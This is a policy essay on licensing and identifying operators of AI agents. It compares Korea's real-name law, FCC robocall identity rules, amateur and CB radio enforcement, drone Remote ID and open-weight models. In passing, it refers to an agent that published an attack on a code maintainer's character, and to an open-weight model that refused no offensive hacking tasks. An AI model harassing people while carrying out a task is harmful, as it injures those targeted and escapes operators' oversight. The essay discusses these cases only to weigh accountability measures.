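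Cho and Kim compared two discussion forums, one that displayed nicknames and one that had always displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions over periods of up to six months before and after the law. The share of abusive posts fell on the nickname forum but not on the other. The fall was concentrated among frequent posters, while occasional posters barely changed.

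Traceability may not explain even this limited improvement. Most large Korean sites had already verified users' identities at sign-up, so many people were no easier to trace after the law. Publicity about the law and prosecutions for online libel might have made frequent posters more careful.

Other evidence on the rule is mixed. Cho and Kim found no effect on how many people took part, but another Korean study, *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010), found fewer posts, comments and participants, and more deleted posts, after the rule took effect. Any fall in abuse may be partly due to people saying less. The communications regulator found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Poynter (2012).

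*User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, a Chinese study, gives more support to real names. It compares two investment platforms that began checking identities at different times, and finds that the quality of users' information improved on the one that started first. Someone who spreads false rumours about a share has reason to fear being traced. The same fear could silence a person with accurate but unwelcome information about the government, and a measure of investment advice wouldn't show that loss.

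The Korean sites also held data that criminals wanted. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company. South Korea then had about 49 million people. The stolen data included encrypted registration numbers, which the government almost never changed at the time. Companies had collected these numbers before 2007, so the law wasn't the only cause, but it gave them a legal reason to continue.

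On August 23, 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law requiring real names online. All eight judges agreed, and they thought fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The court accepted the aim of preventing illegal posts but found that less restrictive means were available (summary in CYRILLA, *Identity Verification System on Internet*). It also saw no evidence that the law had achieved its goals (The Next Web, 2012, *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online*).

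The ruling didn't end identity checks in South Korea. Mobile phone companies still required registration numbers, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013). The same court later upheld checks on message boards run by public bodies by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The court seems to have considered where people post as well as whether they have to identify themselves.

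For AI agents, the Korean experience is stronger evidence against a broad identification rule than against every use of traceable pseudonyms. The law covered anyone who wanted to comment on a large site, however harmless the comment, and left each site to handle the identity data. It also dealt with people who insult others on purpose. An agent's operator might respond differently, by supervising the agent better if victims could complain, but the Korean studies can't show whether this would happen.

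### Identity checks for phone service

In *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), the FCC asks whether American phone companies should have to collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer. The companies would keep this information for four years after the customer left. The FCC hopes to deter illegal robocalls and make the callers easier to find.

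The model is banking. An earlier draft, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), explains that American banks must collect similar details to prevent money laundering and keep them for five years after an account closes. The FCC doesn't seem to have adopted the phone proposal so far. Its vote on November 19 concerned a different measure, which bars several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

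Two American privacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), support action against robocalls but oppose collecting everybody's ID. CDT and EPIC's *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) argues that people who make few calls are unlikely to be the source of robocalls, while fraudsters, often abroad, can supply false documents. More than 7 million American citizens of voting age have no current government photo ID, and someone buying a first phone may have no other number to give.

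The proposal would treat some safety measures as warning signs. The FCC accepts post office boxes from radio amateurs but asks whether phone companies should reject such addresses because scammers use them to hide. Abuse survivors also use post office boxes, along with substitute addresses that some states provide. According to PYMNTS, the National Network to End Domestic Violence told the FCC that much of what the agency seems to find suspicious is essential to survivors' safety.

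Phone companies also have a poor record of protecting data. CDT and EPIC cite a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people. The four largest mobile carriers sold customers' locations to data brokers without consent, and bounty hunters obtained some of the data. The FCC fined the carriers nearly $200 million. Its new proposal would also cover thousands of small companies, which may have weaker security.

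Records collected for one purpose can be used for others. The FCC asks whether the information could help the police investigate trafficking, espionage and influence operations that don't involve illegal calls. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Reason's *Robocalls Are Annoying* (2026), compares the plan to the compulsory phone registration that civil libertarians have long criticised in authoritarian countries.

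Businesses that support stronger checks want them mainly for other businesses. A coalition that includes the Financial Technology Association wants phone companies to collect formation records, an address and the intended use from business callers, regardless of call volume. CDT and EPIC would accept a record-keeping requirement if it covered only high-volume or high-risk customers. The two positions offer some common ground for agents, since a company that contacts thousands of strangers needs anonymity less than a private person who contacts ten.

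A phone company facing the proposed penalty of $2,500 per illegal call would have reason to turn away honest customers with unusual paperwork. Intermediaries could react the same way if they had to answer for agents they hadn't checked, as under amateur radio's rule on forwarded messages. They might collect far more information than they need, or refuse hobbyists altogether. Capping their liability and limiting what they may ask for to a short list would reduce the pressure to do either.

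### Four safeguards

Supporters of identification can reply that a well-designed scheme would reveal very little. It could require a court order to disclose a name, have a neutral third party hold the data, exempt low-risk agents, or let operators prove they hold a licence without identifying themselves. Each safeguard works better against some threats than others.

| Safeguard | Against subpoenas | Against breaches | Against authoritarian governments |
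|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only by legal process | Good if a judge sees evidence first | None | Poor where judges obey the government |
| Neutral third party | Depends on whether it contests weak demands | Good if no single company holds everything | Some, if it is abroad |
| Thresholds by risk | Good for exempt operators | Good for exempt operators | Poor, since the government sets the threshold |
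| Proof without a name | Good at websites, weaker at the issuer | Good at websites, weaker at the issuer | Poor if the government decides who gets a credential |

"Legal process" can mean as little as a subpoena, which a lawyer in some American proceedings can issue without a judge's review. Several state courts demand more before they will unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. A registry for agents could adopt that test and forward notices addressed to an operator's pseudonym. Shambaugh could probably have met much of the test, because he had the post and could show that some of its details were false.

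The test wouldn't help against officials who don't need a judge's approval. In its 2012 ruling, Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule but dismissed a challenge to a separate provision on investigators' requests for users' information. The same day, the Korean campaign group PSPD called on web portals to stop giving investigators this information, in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012). Rules about disclosure also don't stop hackers.

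The escrow that Hadfield and colleagues propose is safer than Korea's system, in which every large site handled identity data. But one escrow company with millions of names would be an attractive target for thieves. The risk is smaller if the registry records what an agent has done and the escrow company records only who operates it, because a thief would have to break into both to connect a person to an agent's actions. Deleting old links between agents and operators also reduces the risk, though a victim who discovers the harm late may then have nobody to sue.

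The neutral party might not resist a subpoena very hard, since doing so costs money and each operator pays it very little. The law could require it to notify the operator before disclosing anything, except where a judge orders secrecy. Keeping the data in another country would make it harder for a repressive government to get, but that government could refuse to recognise foreign registries.

Requiring identification only above a risk threshold protects people most reliably, because there is no record of the operators below it to steal or demand. But governments can change the threshold. South Korea cut its threshold by two thirds in two years, and more than four times as many sites came under the rule. Governments also disagree about what is risky. A democracy might set the threshold by how much money an agent can spend, while a dictatorship might set it by how many people read the agent's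 posts.

The tiers that seem sensible for an exam would also require a licensed operator for an agent that posts publicly unsupervised, yet publishing is where anonymity has its strongest legal protection. Exempting agents that only publish would protect dissidents, but it would also have exempted MJ Rathbun's blog. A compromise would let an agent publish on its operator's own site without registration, but require a traceable pseudonym when it submits work to other people's projects or contacts them directly. Shambaugh could then have complained through the pseudonym attached to the code submission, but an agent that only ran a blog would still be untraceable.

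If a website sees only a credential that proves a fact about the operator without giving a name, a breach of the site won't reveal who the operator is. But a victim also can't identify the operator if nobody can link the credential to them. Designers can solve this by attaching an encrypted name that an escrow company can decrypt, though the operator's privacy then depends on that company.

Insurance could reduce the need to reveal an operator's identity. An agent could prove that its operator has liability cover without naming the operator or showing the policy. If the agent caused a loss, the insurer would pay the victim and raise the operator's premium, and the victim might never need to know whose agent it was. This would work better for a crashed website than for an attack on someone's character, such as the one on Shambaugh, who wanted an explanation and an end to the behaviour more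 than money. The insurer would also hold names that hackers could steal and courts could demand.

The four safeguards do little for a dissident whose own government runs the scheme. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* observes that ruling parties tend to favour real-name policies as a way to silence critics. Such a government could refuse licences to its opponents, or treat an unregistered agent as proof of guilt. Democracies can't prevent that by designing their own registers well, but they can avoid making registration a condition of using the internet. The dissident could then publish on websites abroad that still accept unregistered agents.

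## Who would enforce the rules

A register of operators is little use unless somebody follows up complaints. The FCC polices amateur radio with very few officials, because amateurs do much of the work themselves. The agency eventually abandoned individual licences for citizens band radio, which had call signs but no exam. The US government made drone owners fit electronic identifiers before local police could look up the identifiers themselves.

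### How volunteers monitor the amateur bands

ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* describes a formal agreement under which trained volunteers listen to the amateur bands and collect evidence of misconduct and of exemplary operating. ARRL refers flagrant violations to the FCC, which gives these cases priority. The FCC proposed this system after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff.

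Local ARRL officials used to appoint observers for a similar scheme. The new programme moved appointments to headquarters, CQ Newsroom (2019) reported, and ARRL engaged Riley Hollingsworth, a retired FCC special counsel, to run it. Monitors must belong to ARRL, pass an interview and complete its training. They serve three-year terms, and ARRL can dismiss them for any reason.

Other amateurs can also report violations. They have to state the frequency, date, time and call sign, describe what happened, and give their own name, call sign and telephone number. If the complaint proves valid, the coordinator can send an advisory notice, an informal attempt to solve the problem before the FCC gets involved. The notice comes from headquarters and doesn't name the monitor, so the recipient can't blame anyone nearby.

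The programme also sends good-operator notices. ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions a commendation for a Californian's conduct during an on-air session on rescue communications. That month, a Texas licensee received a final notice that his case was going to the FCC, which could revoke his licence or his right to transmit speech.

ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running* reports that 165 monitors listened for about 4,300 hours in March 2020. Hollingsworth had 30 open cases, five of them about good operating, and had not yet needed to refer any violation to the FCC. He contacted people by letter, telephone and email, and among those who responded, the violations either stopped or had an explanation. Many were simple, such as an expired licence or a beginner using a frequency reserved for a higher class. Two monitors had written software to flag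 such cases on the frequencies used for FT8, a popular digital mode.

Monitoring takes a lot of time per case. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) counts 4,439 hours of listening and 11 advisory notices in a month, or about 400 hours per notice. By October the monthly total had reached 6,221 hours, and ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions one case referred to the FCC and two that the FCC passed to the volunteers. The small number of notices could mean that amateurs mostly behave well, but monitors also learn in training which lapses to ignore.

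### What an amateur stands to lose

Bob Witte, an amateur who teaches licence classes, looked through the FCC's enforcement notices because students often asked whether the agency enforces its rules. His *FCC Enforcement Actions* lists three actions against amateurs from 2022 to May 2024, two of them against the same man. The list is incomplete. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) proposed a $24,000 fine for a Californian who had apparently disrupted other amateurs' scheduled sessions and failed to give his call sign.

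The largest fine against an amateur is $34,000, according to ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee*. The case began in July 2021, when aircraft were fighting a 1,000-acre wildfire in Idaho. Jason Frawley, an amateur with the highest class of licence, transmitted on the fire crews' frequency to warn them of hazards at a radio site, calling himself "comm tech". According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025), the fire operations chief had to leave the fire, drive to the local airstrip and tell him to stop.

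The FCC fined Frawley $10,000 for each of two days of unauthorised transmission and $7,000 for each day of interference. It rejected his plea that he had meant to help. He had passed every exam in amateur radio, so he probably knew the basic rules. The agency proposed the fine eleven months after the fire and confirmed it in January 2025, almost three and a half years after the offence.

If someone ignores even a confirmed FCC fine, the government has to go to court to collect it. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue these penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. But the duty to pay takes effect only after a jury has tried the case afresh, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). An agency that fined the operators of AI agents in the same way would also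 have to go to court, and it might not bother to do so for a few hundred dollars.

Losing the licence is a more immediate threat. In 2021 the FCC told an amateur in Pennsylvania that it would hold up his renewal while it reviewed complaints from monitors. This Week in Amateur Radio's *Via the ARRL* (2021) reports that he withdrew the application, which left him with no right to transmit. Someone in that position can still listen, but may have spent years building a station and becoming known by a call sign.

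Other amateurs also aren't allowed to keep talking to someone who has lost his licence. ARRL's *FCC Announces Enforcement Actions for January-March 2013* (2013) lists five warning letters to radio amateurs that quarter, three of them for communicating with unlicensed people. Losing a licence works as a penalty because the people an amateur wants to talk to have licences of their own to protect. An agent's operator would lose nothing comparable unless the websites and services the agent uses also blocked it.

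### Citizens band radio

Citizens band (CB) radio gave the American public short-distance voice communication. In the 1970s, CB users needed an FCC licence and had to give a call sign, as amateur radio operators did, but they did not have to pass an exam. The FCC had issued only 40,000 licences for citizens' radio by 1958, when it opened frequencies that suited cheaper equipment. GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit for Congress, found that the number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first six months of 1975. FCC staff could spend an average of only about two minutes on each application.

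The FCC called violations of its CB radio rules rampant. In fiscal 1975 it received 31,000 complaints about CB, 55% of all its complaints about radio interference. The rules reserved CB for business and necessary personal messages, but many people used it to chat, which crowded the channels. GAO surveyed business users whose licences were about to expire. Of those who answered, 62% said half or fewer of their calls got through on the first attempt. Truck drivers also used CB to warn each other about police radar.

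A quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal 1974 were failures to give a call sign. Many users preferred names such as "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger". FCC staff often heard a violation but couldn't cite anyone because they didn't know whose station it was. Engineers then had to search by car with direction-finding equipment, and GAO's auditors saw them take up to an hour to find one person. The FCC had planned 13 travelling teams but could afford only four. Their visits didn't permanently reduce violations.

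Fines were small and often went unpaid. The law allowed $100 for each rule broken, but the FCC routinely reduced this to $25. It assessed 1,159 fines in fiscal 1974, and 696 people paid a total of about $55,000. Federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue those who didn't pay.

When FCC inspectors checked trucks fitted with CB, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. The FCC also had no power to fine unlicensed operators. It could only send them a warning letter or, in the worst cases, ask for a criminal prosecution. Applying for a licence therefore exposed people to fines that they could otherwise avoid. A law on agents would repeat this mistake if its only penalty was removal from a register, since that would not affect operators who never registered.

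The Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* summarises a Justice Department memo from February 1974, which called the CB rules "virtually unenforceable". Radios were easy to get, violations were common and hard to detect, and prosecutors and courts considered them harmless.

The FCC considered making every new CB set transmit an identifier automatically. It estimated that it would take six to eight years for most sets in use to have one, because people would keep their old radios. It would also have had to re-register each set after a resale, and it expected some users to disable the identifier. Software can change much faster than radios, but an operator who controls an agent's code can remove an identifier more easily than a truck driver could modify a transmitter.

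The FCC ended individual CB licences in 1983. Nearly anyone may now use an approved CB radio under any on-air name they choose.

### Why the two radio services turned out differently

CB differed from amateur radio in several ways, so we can't tell from its history which difference mattered most. The number of licences alone is a poor explanation, because CB had 1.5 million in 1975 and ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026) gives 735,304 for individual amateurs in April 2026, almost half as many. The speed of growth probably mattered more. CB gained 400,000 licences in six months, more than half of today's amateur total, and newcomers arriving at that rate mostly learn from other newcomers.

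Cheap equipment made this growth possible and also made serious violations affordable. For less than $85, a CB user could buy an amplifier that raised a transmitter's power to about ten times the legal limit.

A lack of technical knowledge probably wasn't the main problem, since nobody needs to study to give a call sign. Some people didn't know the rules, though. A copy cost $5.35 when the licence cost $4, and GAO suggested giving new licensees a simplified version free. An exam would have taught people the rules, but it would probably have done more to slow the growth and select people who cared enough about radio to study.

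That interest also gives amateurs a reason to monitor one another. CB had clubs, and GAO thought their influence could improve behaviour, but the FCC had no programme to make use of it. The amateur rules also let amateurs talk to each other, which is what most of them want to do. The FCC prohibited casual conversation on CB until August 1975.

AI agents currently look more like CB than amateur radio. They are cheap and spreading quickly, and many people who run them have no particular interest in the technology. An exam could slow the growth, but most of those people would see that as a drawback. GAO similarly worried that strict licensing would impede legitimate uses of CB. A scheme for agents would have a better chance if it had few rules and their purpose was obvious to the people who have to follow them.

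### Drones and Remote ID

Drone rules are the closest modern copy of the amateur radio scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration requires people who fly drones for fun to take a free online safety test. The test corrects wrong answers along the way, so everyone who finishes it passes. Commercial drone pilots must score at least 70% on a harder, 60-question exam. Owners must register all drones except recreational ones that weigh 0.55 pounds or less.

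Most registered drones must also broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which the FAA describes as a "digital license plate". A nearby phone can receive the drone's identifier and location over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, add a module, or fly without it at FAA-approved sites. The identifier is a pseudonym that the FAA can trace to the owner through its registry, but the public generally can't.

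The FAA began enforcing the rule in March 2024. That June, GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the police and other local agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a way for them to get registration details, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app to connect to it, but neither agency had a plan or timeline for finishing. Later that year, Fox News reported that local authorities still couldn't access the database themselves.

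Some police forces may not have the technology to read the signal, according to GAO's *Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety*. Training is also part of the problem. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an earlier GAO report in which nine of 11 law enforcement representatives said officers may not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA.

Registration figures can't show how many owners comply. The FAA put the fleet at about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022, but such counts miss drones that were never registered and broadcast nothing. A register of AI agents would likewise include only entries from people willing to register, so officials would need another way to estimate how many people hadn't.

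A website owner or code maintainer would depend on the registry to identify an agent's operator, as a police officer depends on the FAA to identify a drone's. The FAA required drones to broadcast identifiers before it had built the lookup service that would make the broadcasts useful. A legislature should set up a registry that answers inquiries within a day or so before it requires agents' operators to use identifiers.

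Remote ID has one advantage that no identifier for agents could reproduce. It is meant to help officers find the drone's pilot, who is usually close by, and an officer who gets there in time can ask the pilot to land.

### What a determined campaign achieved

Pirate radio (unlicensed broadcasting) is a useful test of how much the FCC can do when Congress gives it stronger powers. The PIRATE Act of 2020 raised the maximum penalty to $100,000 for a single violation and $2 million in total, before adjustments for inflation. It also requires the FCC to search the five worst-affected areas every year and lets it act against landlords who knowingly allow a station on their property.

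In fiscal 2025 the FCC confirmed six fines, proposed ten more and settled three cases, according to its *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The confirmed fines total about $3.55 million, two thirds of which comes from one fine of $2,391,097 against a man in Florida. The FCC's order in the Frawley case cites a 2018 penalty against a person of the same name in the same city, so an earlier fine had apparently not kept him off the air. The broadcasters in the three settlements agreed to pay $26,000 in total and risked much larger sums if they started again.

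These totals give an idea of the FCC's capacity for enforcement, though little idea of how much money the government collected. The FCC had hired six people under the Act since 2020, none of them in fiscal 2025, when the campaign produced 19 fines, proposed fines and settlements. Its targets were easier to find than most agents' operators would be, because a pirate broadcaster transmits from a building and wants the public to hear the signal.

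### The arithmetic for agents

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's AI agent. The table shows the estimated number of cases a year those users would produce at the rates seen on amateur and CB radio. All the rates are approximate, because the amateur rates use the 2026 licence count and the CB rates use 1.1 million licences.

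| Enforcement measure | Cases a year | Cases per 100,000 licences | Cases among 10 million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC actions against amateurs in Witte's list, plus the 2023 proposed fine | 1.7 | 0.2 | 23 |
| FCC warning letters to amateurs and fines, from the first quarter of 2013 | 28 | 3.8 | 380 |
| Advisory notices to amateurs, from January 2021 | 132 | 18 | 1,800 |
| CB fines in fiscal 1974 | 1,159 | 105 | 10,500 |
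| CB violations cited in fiscal 1974 | 9,600 | 870 | 87,000 |

The 2013 figure comes from multiplying a single quarter's figure by four, and one of the two people fined that quarter was a former amateur. Witte's list is incomplete, so the true rate for recent years is probably higher than 0.2. Even so, an agency with enough staff could handle a few hundred cases a year, about 20 times the output of the pirate radio campaign. For comparison, in February 2026 ARRL carried a notice that the FCC was recruiting seven field agents.

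Volunteers would be harder to find. Amateur radio had 165 monitors in early 2020, and 10 million accounts would need about 2,200 to match that proportion. At the January 2021 rate, they would work around 60,000 hours a month, the equivalent of 380 full-time workers. Software could do some of the monitoring, as it does for the two monitors who watch FT8, but people would still have to read the cases it flagged.

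The CB rows are the better warning because, relative to the number of licences, the FCC fined CB users about 28 times as often as it acted against amateurs in the 2013 quarter and still couldn't control CB. A low rate of enforcement was enough for amateurs because most of them were already following the rules. Applying the amateur rate to agents assumes their operators would be equally well behaved, and nothing about the way people adopt agents suggests that.

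Counting accounts could also understate the work of enforcement. An agent can work all night and contact thousands of people, so one careless operator could generate far more complaints than one careless amateur.

A sensible scheme would license Meta as the operator for ordinary use of Muse instead of licensing each customer, so 10 million accounts would need only one license. An agency such as the FTC, which Warner's bill would put in charge of registration, could then audit how Meta handles complaints without investigating its customers one by one.

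People who run agents on their own machines would still need supervision, but their number may be manageable. The estimate of 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet in March 2026 is a rough guide to how many there are, because some people run several copies and some copies aren't reachable. If half a million operators behaved like radio amateurs, the table's rates imply about 90 advisory notices and no more than 20 official actions a year. If they behaved like CB users, an agency would issue more than 500 fines and 4,000 citations a year and probably still fail to enforce the rules. An amateur-style scheme could cope with the first case but would need much more money and automation for the second.

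### Who could monitor agents

The people best placed to notice a problem each see only part of what an agent does.

| Possible monitor | Evidence available | What it may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Times of requests, pages visited, network addresses and any digital signature | Whose agent it was, if a large platform sent the requests |
| Code maintainer | Submitted code, comments and the account's public history | Whether the operator ordered or approved an action |
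| Platform such as GitHub | Login records, contact details, deleted posts and other users' complaints | What the agent did on other sites |
| Model provider | The agent's instructions and the model's replies | What the agent did with another company's model |

Code maintainers are the closest equivalent to volunteer monitors, because they work in public and know what normal behaviour looks like in their projects. They could submit evidence such as the public activity records that Shambaugh used. But maintainers are already short of time, and reviewing other people's agents is less appealing as a hobby than radio. Some might monitor agents if a good report quickly stopped an agent from bothering them.

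Platforms have better evidence and paid staff. They also have a conflict of interest, since an operator may be a paying customer and an active agent may count as growth. A legal duty to pass on complaints about registered agents would help, as would publishing how many complaints each platform received and how quickly operators responded.

A central programme like ARRL's could combine scattered reports. One report of an agent insulting a maintainer might look like a private quarrel, but six from unconnected projects would suggest that the agent's operator wasn't paying attention. The programme could also set up test websites with clear rules for visitors and record which agents ignored them. This would be the nearest equivalent to listening on a radio receiver, and it wouldn't require access to anyone's private messages.

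The report form would need to require more information than ARRL's does. Besides giving the time, the identifier and a description, a monitor should attach the original log or a saved copy of the page, since an agent can edit or delete what it has posted. The monitor should also explain why they believe an agent was responsible. When the evidence is good enough, the programme could send the operator an advisory notice through the registry without learning the operator's name.

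Fast enforcement would matter more than severe penalties. Frawley's case took years, while an agent can research, write and publish an attack within hours. Hollingsworth's telephone calls seem a better model, because many amateurs corrected the problem once somebody told them about it. But an indifferent operator could ignore a notice, so repeated notices would need a consequence, such as suspension from the register.

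### False accusations and vigilantes

An identifier can point to the wrong person. The violations Hollingsworth dealt with in 2020 included unauthorised use of call signs, so a monitor who relied on the call sign alone could have accused its rightful holder. Similarly, a complaint about an AI agent might go to an operator whose signing key was stolen or whose agent was hijacked.

People could also face complaints about agents they don't have. A monitor with less evidence than Shambaugh had could mistake a prolific contributor, or somebody who uses AI to improve their English, for an unregistered agent. The burden of proof should stay with the accuser, because people would find it very hard to prove that they typed a comment themselves.

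Accusers may have motives of their own. A shop could report a rival's purchasing agent, and a maintainer could report a coding agent for being irritating even though its code was fine. Agents could also file complaints in enormous numbers, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that false complaints don't require malice. ARRL's rule that people must give their name and call sign when they report someone would be a good precaution here.

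The monitors need some protection in return. In the 1970s a CB operator in Columbus, Ohio, hit an FCC inspector, challenged him to a fight and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute. A volunteer would have even less backing than a federal official. Under ARRL's practice, headquarters knows who made the report but the person receiving the notice doesn't, which is a reasonable compromise. But if a case led to a penalty, the accused operator should be able to see and challenge the evidence.

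Private enforcement can work alarmingly well. One of Witte's readers describes how somebody kept disrupting his group's conversations by transmitting fan noise. He telephoned the FCC, and an official reluctantly told him where the signal was coming from. When he mentioned the call on the air, the noise stopped. But the official had given a private citizen the location of somebody he was angry with before anyone had heard the other side.

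A registry for agents should refuse that kind of request and offer to forward a message instead. Monitors should have no power to reveal names, impose penalties or order a website to block anyone. They would collect evidence and send notices, and an agency would decide whether to take further action. ARRL's monthly reports are a good model for publicity. They list notices by town and type of violation, so other amateurs can learn what to avoid but aren't given the name of anyone to pursue.

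## Open-source agents and operators who evade the rules

People who mean to do harm with an AI agent are the least likely to register it. They can also operate without permission, because anyone can download and run free agent software and an open-weight model. If they don't register, a licensing mandate would burden honest operators without reaching the dangerous ones.

The objection's conclusion doesn't follow even if its claims about operators' motives and means are both true. Many operators whose agents cause harm, including OpenAI and the owner of the DataTalks.Club database, aren't trying to hide. And someone who can start an agent without permission may still need other people's cooperation before the agent can do much.

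### Who would stay outside the rules

Many operators would break the rules without knowing it, as Ruth, the bicycle-shop owner, would if she changed a setting to let her agent write to strangers. Most would probably register once told they had to, provided it took only a few minutes. The cheapest way to tell them is a notice in the agent software itself, but updates spread slowly. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found exposed copies of Jenkins, a tool for programmers, upgrading at 5% to 9% a month. At that pace, a new notice would take at least seven months to reach half the existing copies, and it might never reach abandoned ones.

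Some hobbyists would knowingly reject the mandate, because they value their privacy or think that nobody should need permission to run software on their own computer. They might keep their agents to places that don't require registration, or use a version of the software without the notice. The scheme's design matters most for this group. A free pseudonym that only a court can trace would win over some people who would refuse to put their names in a public register. Losing them would also hurt the scheme, since hobbyists like these run the exams and monitor the bands in amateur radio.

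Operators abroad may not be breaking any law where they live. They would register only if they wanted access to websites or services that required it. One country's rules could also conflict with another's. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the European Union's transparency requirements may still violate China's labelling rules. Countries could reduce the problem by recognising each other's registries, as many do with driving licences.

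Criminals would ignore the mandate, register under a false name or take over someone else's agent. A mandate would still give prosecutors an extra charge, which may be easier to prove than fraud because it doesn't depend on the operator's intent. But they can use it only after the police have found the operator.

MJ Rathbun's operator was probably closest to the hobbyists. The operator took care to stay anonymous but also came forward, and there is no evidence of a criminal purpose. A mandate might have led the operator to register, give up the experiment, or carry on as before with a little more care.

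### Open-weight models in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

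Other measures mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months for models released since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla makes open-source software and favours open models. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate at the upper end of that range. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

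A delay of a few months doesn't help much with the harms that licensing is meant to address. The attack on Shambaugh was in February 2026, and Kimi now matches the best closed model of early September. Anyone who wanted to repeat the attack could therefore download a better model than any that MJ Rathbun's operator could have rented then.

Some open-weight models also refuse very few requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Its developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

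However, the largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Raschka's model gallery. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who wanted to use such a model would have to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts it, so they would still be dealing with an intermediary.

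Small models can run without such help. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones, without a signal, to diagnose diseased cassava plants. A law that required permission to run any open-weight model would affect these farmers and be nearly impossible to enforce. Mozilla also reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### How many people run their own agents

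OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026). *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* (Franzen, 2026) notes that public interest has fallen a good deal since its peak in March 2026. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, is aimed more at companies. It can record who started a conversation and who gave the agent each instruction. These records would help an employer work out which employee was responsible, but someone running an agent alone can delete them.

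Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw. In January, six days after the release of the first version to include a control panel, Censys found two panels exposed to the internet. By April 7, it had found 85,478. *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports a later Censys count of more than 54,000. Both figures are far below the 500,000 reachable copies reported in late March, but the scanners may have been counting different things. Attackers can't necessarily take over an exposed panel.

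These counts also miss every copy that its owner has set up properly, because strangers can't see it. An agency that scanned the internet for unregistered agents would therefore mostly find careless operators. It could usefully warn them, but scanning would be a poor way to find people who are hiding.

At least some agents built for hacking are visible too. The nonprofit Shadowserver scans the internet for security problems, and its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies of such programs on November 23, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Nearly half were in Asia and over a third in North America. Shadowserver notes that some are for authorised testing. The scans locate the computers but don't identify the people using them, who may be in another country.

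### What an agent needs from intermediaries

The main reply to the objection is that an agent needs more than free software. It has to run on a computer, and it often needs accounts, money and websites that will deal with it. The businesses that supply these could each ask who operates the agent.

| Intermediary | What it can check | Whom it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The customer's identity, and what hardware they rent | People who use their own computers or a host with looser rules | Identity checks on many customers who run no agent |
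| Model provider | The customer's identity, the agent's instructions and the model's replies | People who run open-weight models themselves | More personal data to protect, and less privacy for ordinary users |
| Payment company | The account holder, and how much the agent spends | Agents that spend nothing or use cryptocurrency | Blocked payments for honest operators |
| Email service or platform such as GitHub | Contact details and login records | Agents that use somebody else's account, or need none | Slower sign-up for everyone |
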